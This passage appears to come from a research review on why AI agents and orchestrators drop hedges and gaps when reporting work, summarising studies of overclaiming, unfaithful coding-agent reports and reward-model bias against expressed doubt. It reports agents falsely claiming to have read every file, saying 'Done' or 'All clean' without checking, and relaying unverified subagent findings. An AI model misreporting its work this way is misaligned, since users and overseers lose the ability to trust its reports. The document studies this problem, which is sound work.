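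Every statement in a Kosmos report cites a paper or a piece of code, so a reader can trace it, but about two in five synthesis statements were still wrong. If each half of a merged claim has a good source, the citations may make an unsupported link between them harder to notice.

### A hierarchy that produced more hedges

Extra layers of agents don't always remove doubt from reports. In an experiment by Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), described in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, reports from teams with a manager contained 53% more hedges per 1,000 words than reports from teams without one.

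The hierarchical and flat teams had the same five roles (Researcher, Analyst, Writer, Critic and Manager) and the same tools, data and worker instructions. The Manager could reject a worker's output and order a revision up to twice per run in the hierarchical team, but could only comment in the flat team. Both kinds of team wrote a business report on each of 43 gaming laptops, using product specifications and customer reviews. For each laptop, both teams used the same model in each role.

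The hierarchical reports had 5.03 hedges per 1,000 words and the flat reports had 3.30, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001). Both kinds of report were roughly 1,040 words long, so the hierarchical ones had about two more hedges each. Most of the extra hedges were words such as "possible", "may", "suggests" and "could".

The hierarchical Writer's hedging increased during revision. Its first draft had 3.57 hedges per 1,000 words, not significantly different from the flat report. In the 31 runs where the Writer revised its draft, the rate rose from 3.50 to 5.45. The typical second draft kept 88% of the first, so the Writer mostly left its analysis alone, softened some claims and added a little text. In the 11 runs where the Manager never ordered a revision, the two teams' reports did not differ significantly.

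This is strong evidence against a general rule that hierarchy makes agents sound more certain, because the hedge count doesn't depend on a model's judgment and the successive drafts being compared involve the same product and models. Like the peer-review prompts in the study of defensive writing, the Manager's criticism seems to have made the Writer more cautious.

However, the experiment did not include the step where a subagent's short report replaces its work. All the agents read a shared record of everyone's output, and the Manager reviewed the final text without rewriting it. An orchestrator that compresses five reports into one answer could still drop qualifications, even if its criticism made a subagent add some.

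A higher hedge count also doesn't show that the hedges are in the right places. If a laptop report contains eight specifications copied from the product listing and two guesses about why the fans fail, adding "may" to the two guesses makes it more accurate, but adding "may" to two of the specifications makes it worse and raises the hedge count just as much. Agachan and colleagues found that 85 of the 86 reports had all the specifications right, so almost nothing in that part of the text deserved more doubt. They did not check the accuracy of the analysis, where hedges would have been most useful.

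Their word list is a rough tool for this purpose. It includes "slightly" and "often", which can describe a small or frequent effect without expressing any doubt. It would also miss a sentence such as "only five customers reviewed this model", which gives a reader more information about the evidence than another "may" would. Agachan and colleagues acknowledge that the list can't distinguish justified uncertainty from evasion.

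They think the Writer adds the extra hedges to comply with the instruction to revise, without reconsidering its claims. As support, they report that five model judges rated the flat reports slightly higher for clarity and usefulness. But model judges may simply favor confident prose, and the evidence from people is weaker. Two human raters compared 20 pairs of reports and chose the flat one in 21 of the 39 cases where they had a preference, close to an even split.

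Some of the added hedges may have been a sensible response to claims that the Critic could not verify. The Critic had a tool that compared claims with the product data and labelled them verified, partly verified or unverified. In the hierarchical team, most revisions came directly after the Critic's review, whereas in the flat team the Critic spoke last and the Writer never revised. To find out whether the added hedges were justified, someone would have to match each one to its claim and check the evidence for that claim.

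## Do subagents disclose what they did not check?

To judge whether a hedge is justified, a reader has to know what the writer checked and what it skipped. Suppose a subagent reads 60 of the 100 files in a program and finds no security flaws. Its result is limited by its sample, as was the result of the migraine trial with 24 adults. An orchestrator can find the trial's sample size in the abstract, but it relies on the subagent to report that 40 files went unread.

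An agent overclaims when it reports its work as more complete or more successful than it was. Most experiments on overclaiming use a single agent that reports to a user. They show how readily current models admit gaps in their own work, which a subagent also has to do. But a subagent usually has a narrower job and different instructions, so the results may not fully apply to it. The experiments also don't show what an orchestrator does with such an admission.

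### Reviews with unread files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on five reviewing jobs. The agents had to audit the security of a billing service (100 files), review a cloud configuration (100), decide whether a payments service was ready for release (221), vet a collection of mathematical proofs (240), and plan a software team's next round of work (519). Each set of files fit into the context window of every proprietary model tested. The prompts didn't encourage cheating, and they included a request for the agents to explain how they had scoped the review.

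The researchers logged everything that entered an agent's context, including what its subagents read. They counted a file as read, however long it was, if a tool's output contained at least one line that appeared in no other file. Seeing only the file's name did not count. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

Skipping files can be sensible. In one release check, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had chosen about 100 files by risk and read them in full, and had only run targeted searches on the remaining 120 or so. That disclosure lets readers judge how far to trust the report. But in 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap.

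### False claims and silence

In 52.8% of the 774 incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed that the review was complete. It didn't mention the gap in 27.5% and admitted it in the other 19.6%. The table gives the split for the eight proprietary models, as percentages of each model's incomplete reviews.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | False claim (%) | Silence (%) | Admission (%) |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
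| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59.0 | 0 | 41.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 73.6 | 1.9 | 24.5 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 9.8 | 65.9 | 24.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64.0 | 18.7 | 17.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 of 100 | 34.1 | 56.1 | 9.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 57.6 | 37.3 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 56.4 | 39.7 | 3.8 |

The combined rate of false claims and silence ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, with the four open-weight models between 65% and 85%. Gemini refused the three jobs that involved code.

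Claude Sonnet 5 made the most extreme false claim, reporting that it had read all 240 proofs in full when it had opened only one. In a release check, GPT-5.6 Terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". It didn't disclose that it had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file doesn't put its contents into the model's context.

If a subagent doesn't say which files it read, the orchestrator could ask. A false claim about what it read is worse because it leaves the orchestrator with less reason to ask.

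A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the incomplete reviews after seeing which files each agent had read. When the researchers repeated this eight times, the verdicts all agreed for 91% of the reviews. Most disagreements were over whether a report made a false claim or failed to mention the gap, so the combined figure of 80.4% is more stable than the separate figures for the two categories.

The unread files often mattered. The researchers had planted defects in each set of files, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that read something from every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, partly because many of those admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to find. The first two groups also had different mixes of easy and hard jobs, so the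 difference between 58% and 32% isn't due only to unread files.

An agent can also open a file without checking it. In a side test, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, approved the proof, and reported that it had checked it line by line. A log of opened files would show that proof as read.

The overall rates come from jobs that were made demanding on purpose. Simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behavior, so the researchers used larger ones and spread the evidence for each defect across several places. They also designed the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Claude models. A subagent with only five files to read would presumably skip fewer of them, but the study gives little reason to expect that it would disclose the ones it did skip.

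Newer models are not clearly better at this. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, which is similar to the two regulatory filings that would not open in the start-up example. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions, so the models can report obstacles when the surrounding software includes instructions to do so.

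### When subagents do the reading

Smyth and colleagues also ran an experiment with subagents. Three Claude and three GPT models did the same five jobs, 600 times with instructions to use subagents for substantial parts of the work and 600 times with instructions not to use any. The table gives the number of runs with each outcome.

| Outcome | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
| :- | -: | -: |
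| Every file read, at least in part | 258 | 405 |
| File unread, gap admitted | 66 | 12 |
| File unread, gap not mentioned | 69 | 85 |
| File unread, complete review claimed | 207 | 98 |

Subagents made the reviews more thorough and raised the share of planted defects mentioned in the final report from 50% to 70%. False claims of completeness fell by more than half, but admissions that something had not been checked almost disappeared.

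Because of this, subagents look better or worse depending on whether all runs or only incomplete reviews are counted. With subagents, misleading reports fell from 46% to 30.5% of all runs, so a user who doesn't know whether a review is complete is better off with them. Among incomplete reviews alone, the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. That rise doesn't prove that delegation makes a model less likely to disclose gaps, because subagents finished many reviews that would otherwise have been incomplete, and those may have been the ones in which a single agent would have disclosed the gap.

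The judge saw only the final reports, so the experiment can't show at which step a gap disappeared. Suppose an orchestrator divides 240 proofs among six subagents, and one of them opens 25 of its 40 but reports that it has reviewed its share. The orchestrator then tells the user that the team read all 240. That is false, but nothing in the orchestrator's context contradicts it. For a single agent, Smyth and colleagues could define an overclaim as a statement that conflicts with evidence the agent already has, but that definition doesn't cover the orchestrator's statement.

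Dividing the work also creates more chances for a hidden gap. If each of six subagents independently had a 20% chance of skipping something without mentioning it, the probability that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%.

An orchestrator can reduce the risk by checking what its subagents report. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Claude Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Claude Fable 5 did better in one review of the cloud configuration. It told the user which parts it had read itself and which it had delegated, and it verified the subagent's main findings, including the disabled fraud alarm, before reporting them. Checking reported findings catches false alarms but not the defects a subagent missed, because those aren't in its report.

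### Work reports from real programming sessions

Agents also overstate what their work achieved. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied this in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents.

In one session, an agent had to update a pull request, a proposed change that developers review before adding it to shared code. The agent merged the changes, passed all 225 tests it ran, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded the work to a new branch of the main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent's local work had succeeded, but it reported the task as finished without confirming that the pull request had been updated.

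To classify such errors, Yang and colleagues looked for cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem. They sorted 339 claims into four categories, with some claims in more than one.

| Category | Share of claims (%) | Example |
| :- | -: | :- |
| Overstated task success | 69.3 | An agent tested a plugin with a mock client and assured the user that it would start without hanging. It hung. |
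| Misreported observations | 13.3 | An agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were ten. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4 | An agent claimed that a tool prints no completion message in trial runs. The user had a trial run with the message in it. |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3 | An agent reported a new version as "deployed and healthy", but the health check had covered the old one. |

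These shares apply only to errors that users noticed and agents conceded. The method probably undercounts omissions such as skipped files, because a developer may never find out about them, whereas a plugin that hangs is easy to notice.

For a broader picture, the researchers drew a separate random sample of sessions and compared 435 work reports with the records of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of the reports, and three or more in 13.1%. They say these figures apply to their sample and are not estimates for all of SWE-chat. Even for the sample, the figures could be too low, because the researchers could not confirm or refute some claims from the surviving records and didn't count those as errors.

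Most of these reports went from one agent to a developer, but one case includes a handoff. An agent investigating why an app played no sound received a delegated assessment suggesting that one component's output might not be receiving audio. In its final report, the agent stated as fact that the component's output "doesn't carry audio data", though no test had isolated that component as the cause. The main agent dropped the assessment's hedge when it wrote the report.

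For the plugin case, Yang and colleagues suggest reporting that initialization with a mock client took 19 milliseconds and that startup in the real program "remains to be checked". The next reader then learns both what the agent accomplished and what still needs testing. That information would be just as useful to an orchestrator, which might otherwise build on a plugin that doesn't start.

Someone with the full record can often find such claims afterwards. A checker based on GPT-6 Astra found 87% of the unfaithful claims when instructed to look for the four kinds of error, and 60% when given only a one-line request. In both cases, the checker could read the work that preceded the report, which an orchestrator with only the report can't do.

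### Conclusions drawn after a failed check

Sometimes an agent does run the right check, gets a bad result and carries on. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 97 simulated quality-control projects in which each analysis is valid only if an earlier check succeeds. For example, a calculation of how reliably a process meets its specifications is valid only if a control chart shows that the process is stable. If the process is unstable, the calculation still produces a number, but that number isn't a valid measure of reliability.

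The researchers paired versions of each project so that the same check passed in one and failed in the other. Agents took the right next step 92% of the time after a passed check and 19% of the time after a failed one. They still took a wrong step in 201 of the 272 decisions where they had correctly recorded the result that should have stopped or redirected them, so missing information doesn't explain most of the gap.

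An invalid calculation misleads readers only if the agent includes it in the report, so quality-control experts also read a sample of reports without knowing which model had written them. They estimated that agents acted on invalid evidence in their reports in 47% of decisions where a check had failed (interval 31 to 61%). In the sample, agents had taken a wrong step in 32 such decisions. In 17 of those, they reported a conclusion that the evidence could not support or recommended an action based on it. In the other 15, they withheld the invalid result or used a substitute that the experts accepted. Counting all 32 as overclaims would therefore have made overclaiming look about twice as common as it was.

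A subagent that leaves a failed check out of its report omits the most serious kind of qualification, because a failed check can invalidate a result rather than just weaken it.

Peng and colleagues also tried telling the agents that stopping for a good reason counted as finishing the job. GPT-6 Astra then made the right choice after 79% of failed checks, up from 23%, but its accuracy after passed checks fell from 82% to 67%. The other 12 models still made the right choice after fewer than 50% of failed checks.

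### Limits that never reach the agent

A subagent can't disclose a gap it doesn't know about. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent told a code checker to display only lines containing the word "Checked". After seeing that the tool had checked 236 files, the agent reported "All clean." A later run found a formatting error and showed that the tool can print the same line alongside error messages. The filter would have hidden those messages, so the agent couldn't tell from the output whether the code was clean.

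In other cases the tool does not report its limit. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a research assistant that the Pilsudski Institute in New York uses to search a historical archive. For the year 1920, the archive had 4,772 matching documents, but the search tool returned at most 20 and began its output with "Found 20 document(s)". The agent saw neither the database nor the code, so it had no way to detect the other 4,752.

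Jeffries tested four kinds of missing information. For each of 32 test cases, he wrote one version of the tool's output that omitted a limit and another that stated it. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered a question from each version five times. The last two columns give the percentage of answers that contained an unsupported claim.

| Missing information | Example of the incomplete output | Incomplete wording (%) | Clear wording (%) |
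| :- | :- | -: | -: |
| Scope of the search | "Searched the FULL text", when the tool had searched only the first million characters | 100 | 8 |
| Completeness of the results | "Found 20 document(s)", when 4,772 matched | 62 | 0 |
| Uncertainty of a value | "page 8 of 14", when the tool had estimated the page | 100 | 20 |
| Provenance of a number | A document number with no sign that it isn't a page-scan number | 100 | 94 |

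The 62% is lower than the others partly because the grading allowed answers such as "the search returned 20". Those answers are accurate, but a user might think 20 is the total.

Clear wording hardly helped in the provenance cases, where the user asked for a scan number and the output contained only a document number. Only 7 of 120 answers under the clear wording correctly stated that the output contained no scan number. Most of the others offered the document number, even though the clear wording labelled it as one. Jeffries concludes that the software should reject the wrong type of number instead of relying on a label.

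The improvement in the other three rows can't be credited to disclosure alone, because the clear version of the scope message also instructed the agent not to tell the user that a search term was absent, while the incomplete version allowed it to say so for the transcript. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the facts from that of the instructions. In Sun and colleagues' handoff repairs, a label telling the executor to stop mattered more than a description of the problem, which suggests that the instructions may account for much of the improvement here.

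The percentages also don't show how often agents make these mistakes in normal use. Jeffries built the cases from defects he already knew about, and each agent saw one tool output and could not search again. A working agent might notice that exactly 20 results is a suspicious number and look further. The problem does exist outside his tests, though. He had programming agents inspect two popular open-source agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, and they found a tool with misleading output in each.

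These results are also relevant to the orchestrator, because Claude Code gives it a subagent's report as tool output. An orchestrator that reads "no security flaws found" is in much the same position as an agent that reads "Found 20 document(s)".

Having a second model check the answer may not help. Jeffries showed three verifier models false answers along with the tool output. For scope, completeness and uncertainty, they accepted the false answer in all 90 trials with the incomplete wording and rejected it in all 90 with the clear wording.

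He then took 46 false answers that agents had actually written about scope or completeness, and varied both the verifiers' question and their evidence. When the verifiers had only the tool output, they accepted 96% of the answers if asked whether the output supported them, and 98% if asked whether they were correct. When the verifiers also had the missing facts, they accepted 61% if asked about support and none if asked about correctness. A checking agent that compares a subagent's report with the subagent's own search results would usually be judging support without the missing facts.

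## Why do models drop qualifications?

The best remedy for lost qualifications depends on why models drop them. If models drop hedges to save words, longer reports should help. But if training penalized hedged text, longer reports may just contain more unhedged claims.

Four causes are plausible, and they could act together: shortening, imitation of confident genres, the model's own belief in the claim, and training on human or model preferences. The strongest evidence comes from experiments that change one suspected cause and measure the effect. Researchers have varied the requested genre, the claim in the source and the training signal. But the training experiments measured answers to questions, or summaries of claims that models tend to reject, so the idea that preference training makes models drop hedges from ordinary findings is still only plausible.

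### Shortening

Hedges take up words, so a model that shortens a text may delete them. Belem and colleagues found some support for this. In a regression that controlled for the model and similarity of meaning, shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain than their sources (a coefficient of −0.96 on relative length). But asking for a news sentence raised certainty even after accounting for length and these other factors (a coefficient of 0.74; p < 0.001 for both coefficients).

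They also looked at just the rewrites that were within one word of the original's length. In the news task, several models still raised the certainty of roughly 45 to 55% of these sentences. A model can do this without changing the word count, for example by replacing "suggests" with "shows".

Certainty can therefore be inflated without shortening, but these tests don't show how much shortening contributes when a subagent cuts 50,000 tokens to 1,500. Belem and colleagues selected rewrites that happened to match in length rather than setting the length themselves, and all of them were single sentences. Heavy compression probably removes scope limits and admitted gaps more often than hedges, because "in 24 adults over six weeks" takes more words than "may".

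### Confident genres

Models learn from human writing, and how writers express doubt varies by genre. Science journalists tend to favor firm, attention-grabbing statements, radiologists have conventions for grading uncertainty, and academic writers routinely hedge. Belem and colleagues suggest that models may learn these habits and apply them regardless of the source text.

Their single-sentence experiment tested part of this idea by having the same models rewrite the same findings as paraphrases and as news. All five models changed the certainty of findings more often when writing news. The true effect of genre may be larger than the measured gap, because the instruction to avoid copying phrases probably caused more of these changes in the paraphrases.

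The results for whole abstracts fit the genre explanation less well. Those prompts included an instruction to preserve the academic tone, which should have protected hedges, yet all five models still mostly strengthened claims. Genre could still be part of the reason, because one of the two tasks was a summary for a literature review, where writers often state earlier findings without hedges. Settling this would require training models on different mixtures of genres and comparing their rewrites.

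### The model's own belief

A model might remove "may" from a claim because it already accepts the claim as true. Belem and colleagues tested this by measuring each model's stance on the scientific findings and its certainty about that stance. They combined the two into one score and compared it with how much the stated certainty of each finding changed when the model rewrote it. The rank correlation was about −0.1, where 0 means no relationship and 1 would mean that stronger belief always went with a larger increase in stated certainty.

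This is good evidence that belief doesn't explain most of the inflation in ordinary findings, but the test has two limits. The certainty judge's verdicts on single pairs are noisy, which would make any real correlation look weaker. The findings also came from published research, so the models probably rejected few of them outright.

Zahraei and colleagues studied claims that models do reject, and found a clear effect. Because their paired documents differed only in the central claim, the claim itself must have caused the difference in faithfulness. The effect nearly vanished on political, moral and unsettled scientific questions, where models have no confident view. When models had to state a document's conclusion in one sentence, the average gap between agreeable and disagreeable claims was 30.6 percentage points for safety-related topics, 9.5 for facts and mathematics, and 0.5 for subjective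 questions. (These averages cover 19 open-weight models.)

Asking a model to reason first often made the problem worse. Llama 3.1 70B's gap in the summary task grew from 26.1 to 40.7 points. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned about disagreeable safety-related documents, it nearly always argued that the source was misinformation, then declined to report the source's claim.

The two studies are compatible if belief matters mainly when a model confidently rejects a claim. A subagent would then weaken a finding it thinks is false, but its degree of belief would barely affect whether it keeps the "may" in a finding it thinks is plausible.

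### How preference training could penalize hedges

After learning to predict text, a model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates example answers. Developers then often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the first model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

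Even a mild dislike of hedges among raters could have a large effect. Reward models are commonly trained on the assumption that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where r is an answer's reward and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If raters choose the unhedged version in 55 of 100 otherwise equal pairs, its reward is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

In its standard form, RLHF ideally multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring version of an answer by e^(gap/β), where gap is the difference in score and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behavior. If the unhedged version scores 0.2 higher and β = 0.1, its odds rise by a factor of about 7.4. A model that hedged half its answers before training would then hedge about 12% of them. Real training departs from this ideal, but the calculation shows how a slight preference for unhedged answers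 can greatly reduce hedging.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence for such a preference. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, models without RLHF used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, and models with RLHF did the reverse. The researchers also had an open-source reward model score just the openings of answers to questions about capital cities. Plain openings such as "It's" averaged 4.03, those expressing certainty averaged 0.82, and those expressing doubt averaged −1.86.

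The human ratings behind that reward model were much less lopsided. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Raters didn't favor emphatic certainty, so their bias was only against doubt. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an analysis of six preference datasets, also lists a dislike of uncertainty among the concepts that predict raters' choices.

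Readers also treat plain text as confident text, so a model can make a claim sound certain just by deleting its hedge. In another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, 25 people saw the start of an AI system's answer to a trivia question and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer. They relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings like "I'm certain it's". When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

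### Newer reward models

More recent reward models also penalize hedging. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one Zhou and colleagues had examined and the top model in a standard ranking. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. A good reward model should score a hedged wrong answer above an unhedged wrong one, but all five scored the unhedged one higher. When the correct answer included the hedge, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average.

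Fein and colleagues then found the direction in each reward model's internal activity that separated hedged from unhedged answers, and removed it. The penalty shrank, and average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. They did not train a language model with the corrected rewards.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, studied confidence scores rather than hedges. Reward models scored an answer higher when it was marked with high confidence than when the same answer was marked with low confidence, even if the answer was bad. The researchers retrained a reward model to favor high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones, then used it to train Llama 3 8B. Compared with ordinary RLHF, this reduced the gap between stated confidence and accuracy by 6.44 points on a set of school mathematics problems and raised accuracy by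 2.73 points. The reward can therefore cause overconfidence in answers to questions, but the study did not test whether the newly trained Llama model also preserved another author's doubt.

Preference training might also encourage models to drop scope limits. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared specific answers with vague ones that made many broad claims. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of these pairs, and both reward models and model judges chose the vague answer more often than people did. This evidence is indirect, because a summary that omits the dose and the age group isn't quite the same as an answer full of broad claims.

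The bias against doubt isn't universal. *RewardExplainer* (2026) lists "quantified uncertainty" among the features that one reward model may reward too much, because it makes an answer look more professional. A reward model could therefore penalize "I'm not sure" but reward a confidence interval. Developers can also collect preferences differently. The rating instructions in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) cover whether a text's confidence matches its correctness, so a justified hedge would score well.

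### Do model judges and orchestrators favor confident reports?

Language models increasingly compare answers themselves, both to produce training data and to choose which answer to use. An orchestrator that receives two conflicting reports faces a similar choice. If it favors the more confidently worded one, it will pass over qualified findings even when subagents report them faithfully.

Older LLM judges sometimes rejected correct answers because they expressed doubt. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes an experiment in which judges only had to decide whether an answer matched a reference answer. Llama 3 8B accepted 95% of one set of correct answers in their original form but only 48% after the researchers added expressions of doubt. The larger Llama 3 70B fell only from 95% to 92%, and human judges based their decisions on correctness.

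Recent judges do better when they can work out the answer. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) paired a hedged correct answer with a wrong one that used phrases such as "It is definitively established that". In a separate test, they added invented citations and scholarly language to the wrong answer and left the correct one plain. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct answer.

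| Judge | Wrong answer sounds certain (%) | Wrong answer has invented citations (%) |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0 | 78.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8 | 51.0 |

A false appearance of authority misled these judges far more than a confident tone did. But the questions were factual, and the judges may have known the answers. An orchestrator that sends a subagent to read an unfamiliar trial can't check the subagent's report against its own knowledge, so tone may influence it more.

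The effect of assertiveness on a judge's verdict also depends on the judge's instructions. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one answer more assertive shifted the probability of the verdict by 4 to 11 percentage points under a baseline prompt. The shift was at most 2 points under a second prompt and 8 to 14 points under a third.

Models also differ in how much they value different qualities. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 judges compare answers on 87 qualities, such as specificity and clarity. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed 85.9% of the time on which answer had more of a given quality. This figure excludes two judges that were strongly swayed by the order of the answers. Two orchestrators could therefore agree on which report is more cautious but disagree on whether that makes it better. None of these experiments put an orchestrator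 in charge of real subagents, so a preference for confident reports is a reasonable worry but not an established cause.

### Training that weakens claims

Zahraei and colleagues tracked their effect across training stages, using models whose developers had released intermediate versions. They compared each model after supervised fine-tuning with the same model after direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The table shows the gap in faithfulness between agreeable and disagreeable claims.

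| Model | After fine-tuning (points) | After DPO (points) |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 |

The researchers then did their own training runs with altered data. Removing the safety data made summaries of disagreeable safety-related claims 7.5 points more faithful after DPO, but the overall gap only fell from 21.8 to 20.2 points. Rebuilding the preference pairs so that the faithful summary was always preferred reduced the gap more, from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Preference data therefore causes part of this unfaithfulness. The experiments don't show whether DPO is worse than other methods would be with the same data.

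The Tulu 3 reward model preferred the faithful summary in 97.4% of pairs on subjective topics and 78.6% on safety-related ones, so the training signal did not simply reward distortion. However, a second way of pairing the summaries gave a conflicting result.

Models distorted claims differently in different texts. On safety-related claims in the constructed documents, DPO raised Tulu 3 70B's rate of silently reporting the opposite from 6.2% to 46.9%, while hedging rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%. On 328 real posts containing health misinformation, models almost never reversed the claims and mostly weakened them. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that this was because the posts made their claims less forcefully.

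Preference training can therefore lower expressed certainty as well as raise it, depending on the claim. This may help explain why the direction of change varies so much between models and tasks. For example, GPT-5.4's tendency to weaken findings when writing news would be surprising if preference training always favored firm language.

Researchers could also run a direct test on ordinary findings by having each intermediate version of Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 paraphrase the same hedged sentences, then checking whether more hedges disappear after preference training. If the version from before that training already drops as many, the cause must lie earlier, perhaps in the pretraining text.

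## Does the stated doubt carry information worth keeping?

Dropping hedges matters only if they were informative. Suppose a subagent marks three of its ten claims as doubtful, and those three turn out wrong no more often than the other seven. An orchestrator that deletes the marks loses no information that would help it choose among the claims, and the user gets a shorter answer that is easier to act on. Keeping the marks could do harm, because a reader might discard three good findings and trust the other seven too much.

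This objection is serious because several experiments suggest that models' own hedges are close to this bad. But it applies only to doubt that the subagent itself expresses, and many qualifications are of a different kind.

### Hedges and errors

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested the objection by giving five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in a version without the key name. For example, "Of which tribe was this chief?" leaves out that the chief is Geronimo. The models asked for the missing information or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they answered anyway, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for the complete questions.

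Nobody had asked the models to express doubt, and three quarters of their wrong answers contained no hedge. They hedged wrong answers about as often when the question was incomplete (27.3%) as when it was complete (22.3%), so a reader could not tell from the wording that a model had guessed which chief the question was about.

The hedges still carried a little information. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones. AUROC here measures the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. The hedges scored 0.56, where 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect. In *MRI-Eval* (2026), a test of knowledge about MRI scanners, hedging in 5,460 free-text answers from four models scored about 0.50.

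A model's hedges can track how often it is right. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a system in which a Qwen model stated what it knew about a question. Its claims were right 79.9% of the time when it used words such as "certainly", 41.7% with "I believe" or "likely", and 28.3% with "not sure" or "possibly". But 67% of its answers contained no word expressing certainty or doubt, and those were right only 58.7% of the time.

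A model might also use hedges consistently but in its own way, for instance by writing "perhaps" whenever it is fairly sure. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this in 13 models on 11 datasets. They measured a model's internal confidence in a sentence by asking the model the same question repeatedly and taking the share of answers that did not contradict the sentence. The average of this share over every sentence with "I think" is the model's internal confidence when it writes "I think".

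The averages for different hedges were close together and shifted from task to task. Each model's ranking of its hedges was fairly stable across datasets, but much of that stability came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3 32B, the correlation between rankings on different datasets was 0.88 with unhedged sentences included and 0.27 without them. So an orchestrator that changes a subagent's "possibly" to "probably" may lose little information about the subagent's internal confidence, while one that deletes the hedge loses most of that information.

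### Decorative doubt

Some expressions of doubt aren't about any particular claim. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) separates hedges with an identifiable basis from what it calls performed hesitancy. In "Judging by the biopsy results, the tumour may respond to targeted therapy", the basis is the biopsy results. Calling a relationship "deeply nuanced" has no such basis, because it doesn't identify what is unknown. "It depends on how one defines causation" is similar if the writer offers no definitions.

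Bakhshi compared 75 essays by experts, 75 by other people and 75 by four language models. The models used 0.114 performed markers of doubt per sentence, or about one every nine sentences, which was twice the experts' rate of 0.057. They used somewhat fewer well-founded markers than the experts did (0.242 per sentence against 0.283). Performed markers therefore made up about a third of the models' markers and a sixth of the experts'.

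The essays were arguments about subjects such as philosophy and technology policy, and research reports may contain less filler. The models' prompt also told them to engage honestly with uncertainty, which could have produced some of the filler in the essays. Bakhshi used a language model to label the sentences and did not formally check its labels against human ones. Still, the distinction matters when interpreting hedge counts, such as those for the teams with a manager.

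### Agents' estimates of their own work

Asking an agent for a number avoids the vagueness of hedge words, but the number can also be unreliable. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks, then asked a separate instance of the same model to estimate the chance that each solution was correct (*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*). GPT-5.2 Codex's average estimate was 73%, but 35% of its solutions worked. Across the three models tested, the AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58, so the estimates barely separated working solutions from failed ones.

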